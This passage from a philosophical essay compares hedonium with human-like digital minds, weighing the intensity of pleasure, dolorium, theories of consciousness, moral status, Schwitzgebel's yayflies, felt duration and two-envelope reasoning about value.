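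Other arguments apply better to minds unlike ours. Each additional ten decibels of sound requires ten times as much energy. If pleasure responds to activity in a mind as loudness responds to sound, each further unit of pleasure takes ten times as much energy as the last. Intense bliss would then be possible but very inefficient, and the best hedonium would consist of a huge number of mild pleasures. Gómez-Emilsson rejects the comparison. He thinks that experience itself grows steeply, and that people just find it hard to tell very intense experiences apart. His evidence is that the sizes of bursts of brain activity are heavy-tailed, but nobody knows whether pleasure is proportional to the size of the bursts.

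Knutsson points out that a hedonist who wants to maximise the *sum* of pleasure wouldn't necessarily want hardware that produces the most intense pleasure. It is an open question whether a designer would get a larger sum from fewer, more intense pleasures or from more numerous, milder ones. An intensity gap therefore raises *k* only if the more intense pleasure doesn't use proportionately more energy.

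Evolution gives another reason to expect a low limit on the intensity of pleasure and pain. Michael Plant, a philosopher who works on measuring happiness, argues that sensations use energy, so natural selection would make them only just strong enough to get an animal to act. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that an animal may need a large reserve of feeling for the rare occasions when many good or bad things happen at once. Neither argument establishes how intense a designer could make these feelings. But if Plant is right, natural selection has long favoured energy-efficient ways of producing the pleasure animals feel, so designers may have less waste to remove than the size of the universe might suggest.

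### Combining numbers and intensity

Suppose that hedonium needs between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation of a human-like mind. Suppose also that it feels a hundred times as good as an ordinary human-like mind does on average, and that this intensity takes no extra energy. The improved human-like minds in the table average half of hedonium's intensity, so they are fifty times as happy as ordinary ones.

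| Human-like minds | Overhead gap | Intensity gap | *k* | Share of achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Improved | 10 | 2 | 20 | 5% |
| Improved | 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.5% |

These figures are made up, and only the arithmetic is reliable, but they illustrate how much a hedonist could gain while keeping human-like minds. Making those minds happier recovers a factor of fifty, which is more than the whole overhead gap in the more favourable case.

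A human-like mind probably could not average half the maximum if the maximum were that high. On the slider in Gómez-Emilsson's survey, the label for a pain of 8 described it as so intense that it was hard to think of anything else. If pleasure crowds out thought in the same way, people fifty times as happy as we are might be unable to follow a conversation. Their other faculties would go unused, and the design would be turning into a less efficient form of hedonium. Pearce's hyperthymic people, who are happy and energetic, suggest that great happiness need not have this effect, but nobody has shown that they are anywhere near fifty times as happy as the rest of us.

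The problem eases if pleasure has a low ceiling. If hedonium felt only twice as good as ordinary life, ordinary human-like minds would reach the 0.5 to 5 per cent that the table gives to improved ones. If better software also cut the overhead gap to 1.9, as in the favourable case for redesigned people, their share would be about 26 per cent. Hedonists who hold the total view can therefore get almost any answer between 0.01 and 25 per cent without absurd assumptions. To reach 50 per cent, they need *k* to be no more than 2, which leaves hardly any room for hedonium to have an advantage in both numbers and intensity.

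### Dolorium and the sign of the total

So far the question has been how much pleasure a future holds. A civilisation that can make hedonium can presumably make dolorium, matter optimised for pain, and in that case the total could be negative. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman estimates the net pleasure in a galaxy as

$$V = H E_h - D E_d$$

where *E<sub>h</sub>* and *E<sub>d</sub>* are the energy spent on hedonium and dolorium, *H* is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, and *D* is the pain that dolorium yields per joule. His default expectation is that *H* = *D*. If pleasure needs connections to memory, reflection and decision-making, pain needs them too, so neither should cost more. The sign of the future then depends only on which of the two gets more energy. Shulman thinks that quite weak benevolence could tip the balance, or even the selfish hedonism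 of a few agents who turn themselves into hedonium.

The worst pains humans feel seem much worse than the best pleasures are good, but Shulman doesn't take this as evidence of what designed minds could feel. An animal that dies loses all its future offspring, while one that mates gains only a chance of a few, so natural selection favored making deadly injury hurt more than sex pleases. A designer of hedonium wouldn't need pleasure and pain to guide an animal's behavior, and could make pleasure as intense as possible.

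This is a good reason not to infer *D* > *H* from human life, but it gives us little reason to believe *H* = *D*. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, objects that Shulman assumes the symmetry without defending it. He adds that evolution may also bias us in the other direction, since creatures with a strong drive to stay alive will be inclined to think that happiness makes up for suffering. Any uncertainty about the greatest possible pleasure also applies to the worst possible pain.

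The amount of energy that goes to dolorium matters more the further *D* exceeds *H*. If they are equal, half the energy must go to dolorium before the total falls to zero. If the same energy produces ten times as much pain as pleasure, one-eleventh is enough, and if it produces a hundred times as much, about 1 per cent is. The same arithmetic applies to someone who accepts that *H* = *D* but gives a unit of pain ten times the moral weight of a unit of pleasure.

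Gwern, a commenter on Shulman's post, gave a physical reason to expect pain to take fewer resources to produce than pleasure. Far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, and it is easy to cause horrific pain by stimulating a nerve but hard to cause pleasure. Gwern suggested that pain may go with disordered, high-entropy states and pleasure with ordered ones, which take more work to create and maintain. The reply in the thread was that evolution tied pain to bodily disorder because disorder threatened survival, but designers needn't copy that link, so a blissful program needn't be more orderly than an agonised one.

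Gwern replied that the link returns if a mind cares about the outside world and has true information about it, because pleasing such a mind means putting the world in order. That seems right, but it is more of a problem for human-like minds than for hedonium, because people who respond to good and bad news need their lives to go well, while hedonium as Bostrom describes it takes in no news. If the objection works for hedonium too, it lowers *H* relative to *D*. A future with hedonium and no dolorium would still have positive value, though less of it.

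Another commenter doubted that either hedonium or dolorium would be common, because in a competitive future those who spend their energy on reproduction would outgrow those who spend it on bliss. If a powerful group did want hedonium, its rivals would have a reason to threaten to create dolorium to extort resources from it. A third commenter asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats of extreme pain. But if a group gives in to threats, or its rivals carry them out, a future with powerful hedonists could be worse than one in which nobody cares much about pleasure. Vinding adds that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete and might do the same for advanced minds, even if no one sets out to produce it.

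Knutsson's objection is more fundamental, although he agrees that designers could create beings that feel more pleasure and pain than humans can. He asks whether a joule could produce more units of fear or more units of pride. That question has no answer until somebody defines a unit of each, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. Shulman suggests defining the units by the choices that agents make or the number of neurons involved. Knutsson would like him to explain how either supports *H* = *D*. For instance, we can use neuron counts to work out the resources a given amount of pain requires only once we know which amounts of pleasure and pain to compare.

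Comparing pleasures and pains through people's choices looks more promising. We could call a pleasure and a pain equal in size if someone who had experienced both would be indifferent between having both and having neither. *H* = *D* would then mean that the pleasure from a joule of hedonium just makes up for the pain from a joule of dolorium. But people in agony sometimes say that nothing could make up for it, and they may say the opposite a week later. Vinding objects that settling on any exchange rate means overruling those who are suffering most. If Knutsson is right that no exchange rate exists, a future of pure hedonium could still be good and one of pure dolorium bad, but the value of a mixture would be neither definitely positive nor definitely negative.

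On some views, even pure hedonium wouldn't have positive value. Epicurus is often read as holding that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, and Vinding finds it plausible that no experience is better than being wholly undisturbed. On this view, food is pleasant because it relieves hunger, and love because it relieves loneliness. Vinding cites a meditator, Roger Thisdell, who has experienced jhanas, MDMA and other kinds of intense bliss but still denies that pleasure is positive. Other meditators describe the same states as ecstasy, so introspection doesn't settle whether pleasure is positive.

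Pleasant surprises are hard to explain on this view because, as Moen observes, someone can enjoy a surprise before having had time to form any desire for it. A defender could say that the surprise relieved boredom or tension the person hadn't noticed. But if unnoticed needs can explain any pleasure, it is hard to see what could count against the view.

If the view is nevertheless true, *H* is zero. Hedonium would be exactly as good as the lifeless matter it was made from, and any dolorium or ordinary suffering would push the total below zero. Human-like minds that were never disturbed would be just as good as hedonium. For a hedonist, the best feasible future would then be no better than an empty universe, and there would be no achievable value for either design to capture.

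## Whether hedonium would be conscious and how its welfare would count

The estimates of *k* so far assume that hedonium feels pleasure. If it feels nothing, a galaxy full of it is worth no more than the dust and gas it was made from. Nobody knows whether experience is possible without any of the faculties that Bostrom's hedonium lacks.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by what consciousness is thought to depend on: a system's behaviour, the computation it performs, the pattern of cause and effect inside it, its life as an organism, or its interactions with its environment. They combine a person's confidence in each view with evidence about a system to estimate the probability that the system is conscious. For today's large language models, their illustrative results run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on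 the assumptions. They warn that this spread shows how sensitive the method is to those assumptions and isn't an established range.

Hedonium would probably do badly on such an assessment. Chandaria and colleagues observe that the signs of consciousness overlap closely with the features that general intelligence needs, and hedonium has no general intelligence. How much this counts against hedonium being conscious depends on why the two overlap. Researchers developed most of these theories by studying intelligent people who can talk about their experiences, so they may have mistaken some features of intelligence for features of consciousness.

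### What a designer could remove

In global workspace theory, consciousness involves separate processes competing for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning information to all the others. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a version in which only this competition and broadcast matter, so a conscious system needn't resemble a human mind. Hedonium would then need some processes that compete and some that receive the result, but these wouldn't have to be vision, memory or speech. Broadcasting a signal of bliss to a few trivial processes might be enough.

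Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, describes a problem for these theories that researchers call the "small network argument". If we reduce a theory to its essentials, a few interacting neurons can often do everything it requires. We can conclude either that tiny systems are conscious, in which case hedonium could run on very few resources, or that the theories leave something out. Albantakis notes that researchers can validate a theory of consciousness only in people who can report what they feel. Hedonium couldn't report anything, so experiments can't easily settle which conclusion is right.

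*Systems Explaining Systems* (2026) summarises higher-order theories as holding that a mental state becomes conscious when a higher-order system represents it. Hedonium would then need a part that registers its own pleasure, which may not take much computation. Some theorists in this tradition require far more. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau claims that consciousness needs a subsystem for forming beliefs and making rational decisions in general. If he is right, hedonium would need much of what it was supposed to leave out. If half of a human-like mind's overhead had to stay, the same energy could run at most twice as many hedonium minds as human-like ones.

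If integrated information theory is right, a designer could remove nearly all of a mind's functions and leave it conscious, but would have to keep its dense connections. The theory equates consciousness with the extent to which a system's parts affect one another in ways that can't be split into independent pieces. Albantakis says this explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience despite having more neurons than the cortex: its modules are fairly separate, and signals pass through them mostly in one direction. Proponents usually illustrate the theory with networks of three to six on-off units, so on this theory a conscious system could be very small.

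On this theory, Bostrom's shortcuts could remove the pleasure. A lookup table stores a result and skips the interactions that first produced it, and the pleasure may have been in those interactions. The hardware also matters, because the theory concerns physical causes and effects rather than the program. A digital person on an ordinary computer might therefore feel nothing, even if the program copied a brain exactly. Hedonium might be easier to make conscious, since building many copies of one small, densely connected circuit is presumably easier than wiring a machine like a whole brain.

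A system could be conscious without feeling anything good. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* notes that there are relatively few well-developed theories of what makes experience pleasant or unpleasant. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, holds that all pleasure is pleasure *about* something. He gives the example of an injured motorcyclist under a powerful anaesthetic who feels no sensations but is still pleased by the thought that he has survived. If Smithies is right, bliss with no content is impossible, and hedonium would need at least one sensation or thought to enjoy, though this wouldn't take much energy.

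### Doubts that both designs share

Biological theories exclude hedonium for a different reason. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes several, including Anil Seth's, which ties consciousness to the way living things maintain themselves, and Dean Buonomano's, which ties it to the continuous real-time dynamics of biological systems. On views like these, digital hedonium and digital human-like minds would both probably feel nothing.

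A forum post, *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, warns that people could fill the future with "zombies", which act as we do but have no experiences. People tend to judge consciousness by behaviour, so a company that sells digital companions has a reason to make them seem conscious, whether or not they are. This danger is greater with human-like minds than with hedonium, because a zombie could convince people that it had feelings, while a civilisation would build hedonium only if it already trusted some theory on which hedonium feels pleasure. The danger is smaller for detailed digital copies of brains, since a copy keeps whatever organisation the brain has.

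To see how much of the doubt separates the designs, let *d* be the chance that digital minds can be conscious at all. If they can, let *p* be the chance that a human-like one is conscious and *h* the chance that hedonium feels pleasure. Let *k* be hedonium's advantage per joule when both are conscious. The ratio of their expected values is

$$\frac{d\,h\,k}{d\,p} = \frac{h}{p}\,k$$

so *d* drops out. If *p* is 90 per cent, *h* is 10 per cent and *k* is 1,000, hedonium is still about 111 times as good in expectation. Someone who makes this calculation thinks hedonium will probably turn out to be worthless, yet would choose it anyway.

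*d* matters again if the alternative is a population of biological people, whose consciousness nobody doubts. A 10 per cent chance that digital minds can be conscious would cut hedonium's expected advantage over that population by a further factor of ten. More research may not help much. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that all our evidence about consciousness comes from organic creatures, and that we hit an "epistemic wall" when we apply it to machines. Existing theories propose conditions that suffice for consciousness, but none explains *why* they suffice, so we can't tell whether they would also suffice in a system made of something else.

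### Whether feeling is enough to matter

If hedonium feels pleasure, most philosophers who connect moral status with experience would say that it matters for its own sake. They disagree about "Vulcans", imaginary beings who are conscious but never feel anything good or bad. David Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work, and concludes that consciousness is enough for moral status. Smithies thinks a being also needs the capacity for pleasure or displeasure. He replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save an hour, although a rainforest has no welfare. Hedonium that feels pleasure would have moral status on both views.

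Smithies also discusses Andrew Lee's example of a universe containing a single creature that feels only pain. He says the appearance of consciousness there may be a marvel, but it is unfortunate for the creature, which would be better off not existing. The creature has no projects, relationships or life story. If its pain is still bad for it, it's hard to see why pleasure wouldn't be good for an equally simple creature. So anyone who thinks dolorium would be terrible for its own sake but denies hedonium moral status has to explain the difference. They could say that pain matters in a way that pleasure doesn't, but then they wouldn't be excluding hedonium because it is simple.

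If welfare counted only in beings with a continuing self, hedonium's welfare would not count if it had no memory. But we would still relieve the pain of someone with amnesia so severe that they forgot each moment as it passed. A being without a continuing self might lose nothing when another replaces it, but its feelings could still count while they last.

Other philosophers base moral status on agency. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider the principle that beings with at least human-level capacities for conscious practical deliberation deserve at least equal rights with humans. Hedonium doesn't deliberate, so the principle gives it no rights. The principle also doesn't directly determine which beings to create, because beings have no rights before they exist. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also point out that if rationality and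 emotional depth put us above other animals, beings with more of both might stand above us. It would be suspiciously convenient if humans had just crossed the last threshold that mattered. Basing moral status on agency would rule out hedonium, but human-like minds might still fall far short of the best design.

Even if feeling is enough for moral status, some beings that feel may have more status than others. Chalmers allows the degree to vary with a being's psychological complexity. If hedonium's pleasure counted for a hundredth as much as the same pleasure in a person, its advantage would shrink by a factor of a hundred. This discount shouldn't include the possibility that a simple mind might feel less than a complex one, because the comparison of intensities already accounts for that.

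### Yayflies

In Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker* (2022), a character engineers a gnat called the yayfly. It has no mouth, and it can't avoid predators because its designer has removed nearly everything from its brain except pleasure. As an adult, it flies towards the horizon in ecstasy for a few hours and then dies. Yayflies are more or less hedonium made from insects, so the doubts about digital consciousness don't apply to them.

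The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses them to test classical utilitarianism. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, gives them only a 0.1 per cent chance of being sentient. If they are, he supposes, each gets a millionth of the pleasure in an average human lifetime, which he rounds up to 100,000 days. He also supposes that the resources that sustain one person for a day could produce a hundred million yayflies. In units of one human lifetime's pleasure, the expected value of the yayflies that could replace one person is

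$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 10^8 \times 10^5 \times \frac{1}{10^6} = 10^4$$

Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, but his own figures make it ten thousand.

Some of these figures favor the flies more than they appear to. A hundred million yayflies weigh about 100 kilograms, as much as a large person, but the farm has to grow a new 100 kilograms of them every day. That probably takes at least 100 kilograms of food a day, while a person eats about two. Accounting for this reduces the answer to 200 or less.

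Each gnat is assumed to get a millionth of the pleasure in a 100,000-day human life, which is as much as an average person gets in 2.4 hours. Since an adult gnat lives for only a few hours, the calculation assumes that it feels roughly as much pleasure per hour as a human does. That might be right for a gnat designed for ecstasy. But if it felt a millionth as much per hour as we do, the expected value would be at most 0.0002, and the person's life would be worth far more. The result depends much more on how much pleasure a small brain can feel than on the 0.1 per cent chance that it feels any.

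Sebo (2023) named the general problem in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*. Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Sebo replaces the barely happy people with ants. If the ants would have more pleasure in total than the humans, utilitarians should prefer the ants, other things being equal. In a more extreme case, which he calls "Pascal's bugging", creatures such as microbes could take priority over everyone else if there are enough of them, even if the chance that they feel anything is minute.

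Sebo accepts both conclusions in theory but thinks utilitarians could avoid some of their consequences in practice. His reasons are that we don't know how to give insects good lives, since most of those born in the wild die young, and that humans have to survive for anyone to create large happy populations later. Neither reason favors human-like minds over hedonium, because hedonium's designers would control how it felt and the hedonium would itself be the large happy population. Sebo thinks networks of artificial minds could probably hold far more happy beings than space stations full of people and animals.

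Sebo also lists the assumptions that a critic could reject. One is that we must always do what is best. Rejecting it might mean that nobody has to build hedonium, but wouldn't change how much better hedonium is. A critic could also ignore astronomically small probabilities, which helps with microbes but not for someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that hedonium is far better than people. To change the comparison itself, a critic has to reject either hedonism or the total view. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested that rejecting utilitarianism isn't enough, because anyone who thinks that pleasure is good for those who feel it, and that more welfare is always better, reaches much the same conclusion.

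### Counting subjects and copies

The yayflies are clones, but each has its own brain and lives its own few hours, and nobody would count them as one fly. It is less clear how to count experiences in software. Suppose two computers run the same blissful program in step. Most people would say there are two experiences, because either computer could stop without affecting the other's bliss. Someone who thinks an experience is a pattern, as a novel is a sequence of words, might say there is only one experience, which exists in two places.

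If exact copies were literally one experience, a universe of identical hedonium would contain a single moment of bliss. Human-like minds would lose nothing, since no two would be exactly alike. But a designer could get round this by giving each copy of the hedonium a slightly different sensation to enjoy. The objection would then need an account of how different two experiences must be to count separately. (A copy could also be a separate experience and still add less value than the original, which is a question about the worth of variety.)

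Bostrom's idea that many hedonium minds could share one physical process raises the problem of how to count their welfare. The Global Priorities Institute asks how we should weigh the number of subjects who undergo an experience, and how far they overlap, against the number of experiences. If we count subjects, a designer could multiply hedonium's value with almost no extra energy by finding more subjects in the same process. Doing so would add no value if we count physical processes instead. We could not tell from energy use or behaviour which count was right.

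The same uncertainty already arises with existing systems. Chandaria and colleagues report that Chalmers distinguishes several candidates for what a person is talking to in a conversation with a language model, including the model, the particular hardware that runs it, and the "thread" that holds one conversation's memory. There are enormously more of some candidates than others, so a moral total could vary just as much depending on which candidate is counted, even if what the machines do stays the same.

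Human brains may also contain more than one subject. Sebo takes seriously the possibility that nematodes, worms with about 300 neurons, are sentient. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nearly 300 million groups of 300. If a network that small can feel, perhaps some of these groups do too, and an ordinary person may have far more welfare than we thought. Integrated information theory avoids this result by holding that only the network with the most irreducible causal power is conscious, and not the smaller ones inside it. Anyone who argues that hedonium would need few resources because small networks can feel must either adopt a rule like this or also count the small minds inside human brains.

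### How long an experience lasts

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds might have superhuman welfare partly because they could run fast enough to have a lifetime's experiences within hours. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that they are wrong about which kind of time matters.

Mogensen distinguishes how long an experience *feels* from how long it lasts by the clock and how long someone *believes* it lasted. Most people find it natural that felt duration should determine how bad a pain is. He considers two accounts of what felt duration is, both of which he finds plausible. On one, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us, as people report after car accidents. But a pain doesn't seem to get worse merely because thoughts run faster alongside it.

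On the other account, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels slower when there are more frames per second. Flies can detect flicker at 200 to 350 cycles a second, compared with about 60 for humans, so a yayfly's hours might count for three to six times as much as ours. Mogensen objects that consciousness could also be continuous, with no frames to count, and an eight-hour continuous pain would surely be worse than a one-second one. Perhaps there are unconscious gaps between frames, and a faster mind fills more of them. If a conscious moment lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, filling the gaps can multiply the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. A millionfold increase would require us to be unconscious for nearly all of our waking lives. This explanation also ends up relying on clock time, since the pain gets worse by taking up more of it.

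The strongest intuition on the other side is that if we replayed a recording of someone's whole life on a computer, playing it faster shouldn't change how good the life was, because the person couldn't tell the difference. Mogensen answers with a mind that has almost no memory and feels a constant pain, existing for one second in one case and two in the other. We can match every moment of the shorter pain with an indistinguishable moment of the longer one, yet the longer one is surely worse.

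This mind is practically dolorium, so the example is a good guide to how we should measure hedonium. It shows that experiences can match moment for moment and still differ in value. But it doesn't show that clock time is the right measure, because the mind that lasts two seconds might also perform twice as many computational steps, in which case someone who counted steps would agree that its pain was worse. Mogensen replies that abstract models of computation leave out time altogether, which many people regard as a defect in a model of the mind.

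If welfare is measured by clock time, a civilisation should run its minds slowly. A program at half speed performs half as many operations per second, so an hour of constant bliss would take half the energy if each operation uses the same amount. The best hedonium would run as slowly as it could without losing consciousness, which some people will take as a reason to reject clock time as the measure. Slowing down would help digital people as much as hedonium, so *k* would change only if one design could run more slowly than the other.

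*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft thesis on the EA Forum, defends felt duration against Mogensen. It argues that welfare matters because it is good or bad for a subject, so we should measure how much of it happens to the subject. It also argues that subjective time is probably the rate of thought relative to outside events. This measure might work for human-like minds, but hedonium as Bostrom describes it has no thoughts and takes in no outside events, so on this account its pleasure has no felt duration. A defender of felt duration would need another measure for hedonium and a way to convert between the two.

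### Two envelopes

Suppose someone gives 5 per cent credence to hedonium being worth 1,000 times as much per joule as human-like minds, and 95 per cent to it being worth a thousandth as much. If a joule of human-like minds is worth 1, the expected value of a joule of hedonium is

$$0.05 \times 1{,}000 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 50$$

so hedonium wins by about 50 to 1. But if a joule of hedonium is worth 1, the expected value of a joule of human-like minds is

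$$0.05 \times 0.001 + 0.95 \times 1{,}000 \approx 950$$

and human-like minds win by about 950 to 1. The credences and ratios are the same in both calculations.

The name comes from an old puzzle in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other, and you hold one at random. The other seems equally likely to contain double your amount or half of it, which makes it worth 1.25 times yours on average, so swapping seems better. But once you have swapped, the same reasoning would favor swapping back. The mistake is to treat "your amount" as one fixed sum, when it is the smaller sum if the other envelope has double and the larger if the other has half.

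With hedonium, the quantity that may not be fixed is the value of the unit. Let a joule of human-like minds be worth *a* if hedonium is far better, and *b* if hedonium is far worse. Hedonium has the higher expected value when

$$0.05 \times 1{,}000a + 0.95 \times 0.001b > 0.05a + 0.95b$$

which is true when *b* is less than about 53 times *a*. Each choice of unit amounts to an assumption about *b*/*a*.

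| What stays the same in both cases | *b*/*a* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The value of human-like minds | 1 | Hedonium wins by 50 to 1 |
| The value of hedonium | 1,000,000 | Human-like minds win by 950 to 1 |
| The value of the better design | 1,000 | Human-like minds win by 19 to 1 |

Using human-like minds as the unit makes sense if our only doubt is about what hedonium feels. We know what our own pleasures are like, and learning that hedonium felt nothing wouldn't make them any better or worse. This also justifies Schwitzgebel's calculation for yayflies, since his doubt is about the flies. There is no similar argument for using hedonium as the unit, because nobody has had its experiences.

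The doubt may instead be about what matters. Someone might think hedonium is far worse than human-like minds because friendship and achievement are worth much more than pleasure. A human life has more value on that view than on one that counts only its pleasure, so *b* is greater than *a*. To say how much greater, we have to compare amounts of value between moral theories, which is a separate problem. The last row of the table avoids the comparison by giving the better design the same value in both cases, much as the scale of achievable value does. But this assumes that the stakes are the same whichever view is true, and a hedonist would say they are far higher if hedonism is true.

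Another suggestion is to average the ratios on a logarithmic scale, which gives the same answer whichever design is the unit. Here it makes human-like minds about 500 times as valuable as hedonium. But the method fails if there is any chance that hedonium feels nothing, which is the possibility that makes people doubt hedonium. One of the ratios is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and hedonium ranks below human-like minds however good it might otherwise be.

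It seems better to separate the doubts. Suppose that, of the 95 per cent, 45 points come from thinking that hedonium would feel almost nothing and 50 from thinking that much besides pleasure matters. We can value human-like minds at *a* for the 45 points and at a higher value, *b*, for the other 50. Hedonium is then the better choice unless *b* is more than about 99 times *a*. So the choice depends on whether someone who values friendship and achievement thinks these goods make a human life about a hundred times as valuable as its pleasure alone.

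## What each theory of wellbeing says about the two designs

If hedonism is true and hedonium feels pleasure, hedonium is probably far better than human-like minds. Most people find this hard to accept, so hedonists have to explain why a universe of hedonium seems empty to so many of us.

### The case for hedonism

One explanation is that we can't imagine what hedonium would be like. Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, thinks people picture a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip. If they could experience the best possible pleasure, he writes, they would find "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". According to an Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom similarly thinks that wireheading disgusts us because its nearest equivalents, such as drugs and pornography, are shallow. In the discussion below *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman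 suggests that our intuitions are skewed because we have so little experience of pleasures as strong as hedonium's.

This reply works well against disgust, but less well against someone who agrees that the bliss would be wonderful and still thinks other things matter. It also fits poorly with the simplicity that makes hedonium efficient, because a mind that felt victorious would presumably need some idea of a contest.

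Another defence comes from the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who argues in *Precis of The Feeling of Value* that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly whenever we feel it. People disagree about most ethical questions and can't settle them by experiment, so if she is right, we have better evidence that pleasure is good than that friendship or knowledge is.

Carlsmith thinks the argument fails even if we do know our own feelings directly. We would then know how pleasure feels, which is a fact about our minds. The claim that anyone ought to promote that feeling is a further one, and it needs the same kind of support as the claim that friendship matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry adds that even if the feeling of pleasure does show that pleasure is good, it can't show that nothing else is. So if Rawlette's argument worked, it would count against the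 view that hedonium is worthless, but it wouldn't show that pleasure is the only valuable thing about human-like minds.

Hedonists can also try to explain away the belief that other things are good in themselves. Friendship and achievement usually bring pleasure, so perhaps we believe they are good in themselves only because we have long associated them with it. According to the encyclopedia entry, this explanation needs evidence that our beliefs arise in this way, and the argument also works in reverse. Pleasure tends to help people achieve things, so someone could equally say that we value pleasure only because we associate it with achievement.

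### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. You float in a tank while the machine gives you whatever experiences you like, and you believe they are real. Many people say they wouldn't plug in. Nozick argued that this is because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. He added that we also want to be a certain sort of person, and that someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob".

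People might refuse to plug into the experience machine simply because it means abandoning the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in one, and many chose to stay.

*Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) uses Roger Crisp's version of the case, in which nobody has to leave anything. Life A is full of pleasure, knowledge, friendship and love. Life B feels exactly the same from the inside, but a supercomputer produces all the experiences, and the person has no friends and knows very little. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them. Pummer, who is sympathetic to hedonism, agrees that A seems better.

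Crisp thinks the experience machine is a distraction. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, he imagines a more sophisticated one, in which many people share a virtual world where they make choices, form friendships and achieve things. Climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro takes the same planning and skill as climbing the real one. If this life still seems worse than ours, the objection applies to every theory that doesn't value being in the real world for its own sake, including most non-hedonist ones. Crisp says that if anything is wrong with hedonism, it's that it leaves out goods other than pleasure, and a critic can say so without mentioning a machine.

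A commenter on Crisp's post replied that the machine does isolate the important point that a good life can't rest on beliefs that are nearly all false. Crisp answered that we can make this point by comparing two people with equal pleasure, only one of whom knows a great deal.

His argument is good news for digital people, who would live in virtual worlds. Their friends would be other conscious people, and they could know that they lived on a computer. In an example of Carlsmith's, by contrast, a neighbour who has become convinced of hedonism drugs Phoebe, a physicist, and puts her in an experience machine. The family she sees there is not conscious, and her theories are false even about the physics of the machine's world.

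Phoebe had also refused in advance, emphatically and in writing. Carlsmith says that his own intuition about the case is directly about the violation of her will, rather than whether her life has become worse. Making hedonium from a lifeless star violates no one's will, so that part of the intuition doesn't apply. The judgement that two lives with *equal* pleasure can differ in value still does. But hedonium might offer a thousand times as much pleasure for the same energy, and we can't learn from the machine case whether the other goods are worth more than that.

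### Friendship and knowledge by the joule

An objective-list theorist has to say how much goods other than pleasure are worth. Arbital's *Complexity of value* quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including health, truth, understanding, wisdom and beauty. Pleasure is also on the list, so hedonium would have some value.

Suppose that a joule spent on human-like minds yields 1 unit of value from pleasure and *n* units from everything else on the list, while a joule spent on hedonium yields 1,000 units from pleasure and nothing from the rest. Suppose also that a third design, made for friendship and discovery, produces a hundred times as much of the other goods per joule as human-like minds do and, for simplicity, no pleasure.

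| *n* | Human-like minds | Hedonium | Minds made for the other goods | Human-like share of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 11 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 101 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

Human-like minds are more valuable than hedonium when *n* is above 999. But their value never exceeds 1.1 per cent of the best design's, because the third design also becomes more valuable as the other goods count for more. Rejecting hedonism gives someone a reason to prefer people to hedonium, but critics of hedonium often miss that it doesn't by itself show that people are anywhere near the best that the energy could produce.

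The result depends on the hundredfold advantage, which is made up. If the third design were only twice as good as human-like minds at producing the other goods, anyone with a large *n* would put the human-like share at about half.

Some gains look easy. A person who sleeps for eight hours and spends another eight on chores has eight left for friends and discoveries, so a mind that needed neither would have three times as long. Digital people could have this advantage too and still be recognisably human. Other gains would take us further from human minds, such as knowing the whole of physics at birth or having the recombined friendships that Shulman and Bostrom suggest. Pummer argues that there is no limit in principle to how much knowledge or friendship a life could contain, since it could always be longer or run faster. But this is a claim about what is possible, and doesn't show that knowledge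 or friendship would take fewer resources to produce.

An objective-list theorist can resist some of these shortcuts. If friendship requires a shared history, a designer can't implant memories of one, because they would be false. The two friends have to live through the years, which takes more computation. Achievement may likewise require real effort and a real chance of failure. These conditions rule out the imitations that need the least computation, but I see no reason why only human-like minds could meet them.

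Another way to resist is to tie wellbeing to human nature, so that a human's life goes well when it develops human capacities. This might explain why a human shouldn't want to become something else, but not why a civilisation should create humans in distant galaxies instead of creatures with a different nature, which would flourish in their own way and perhaps on much less energy.

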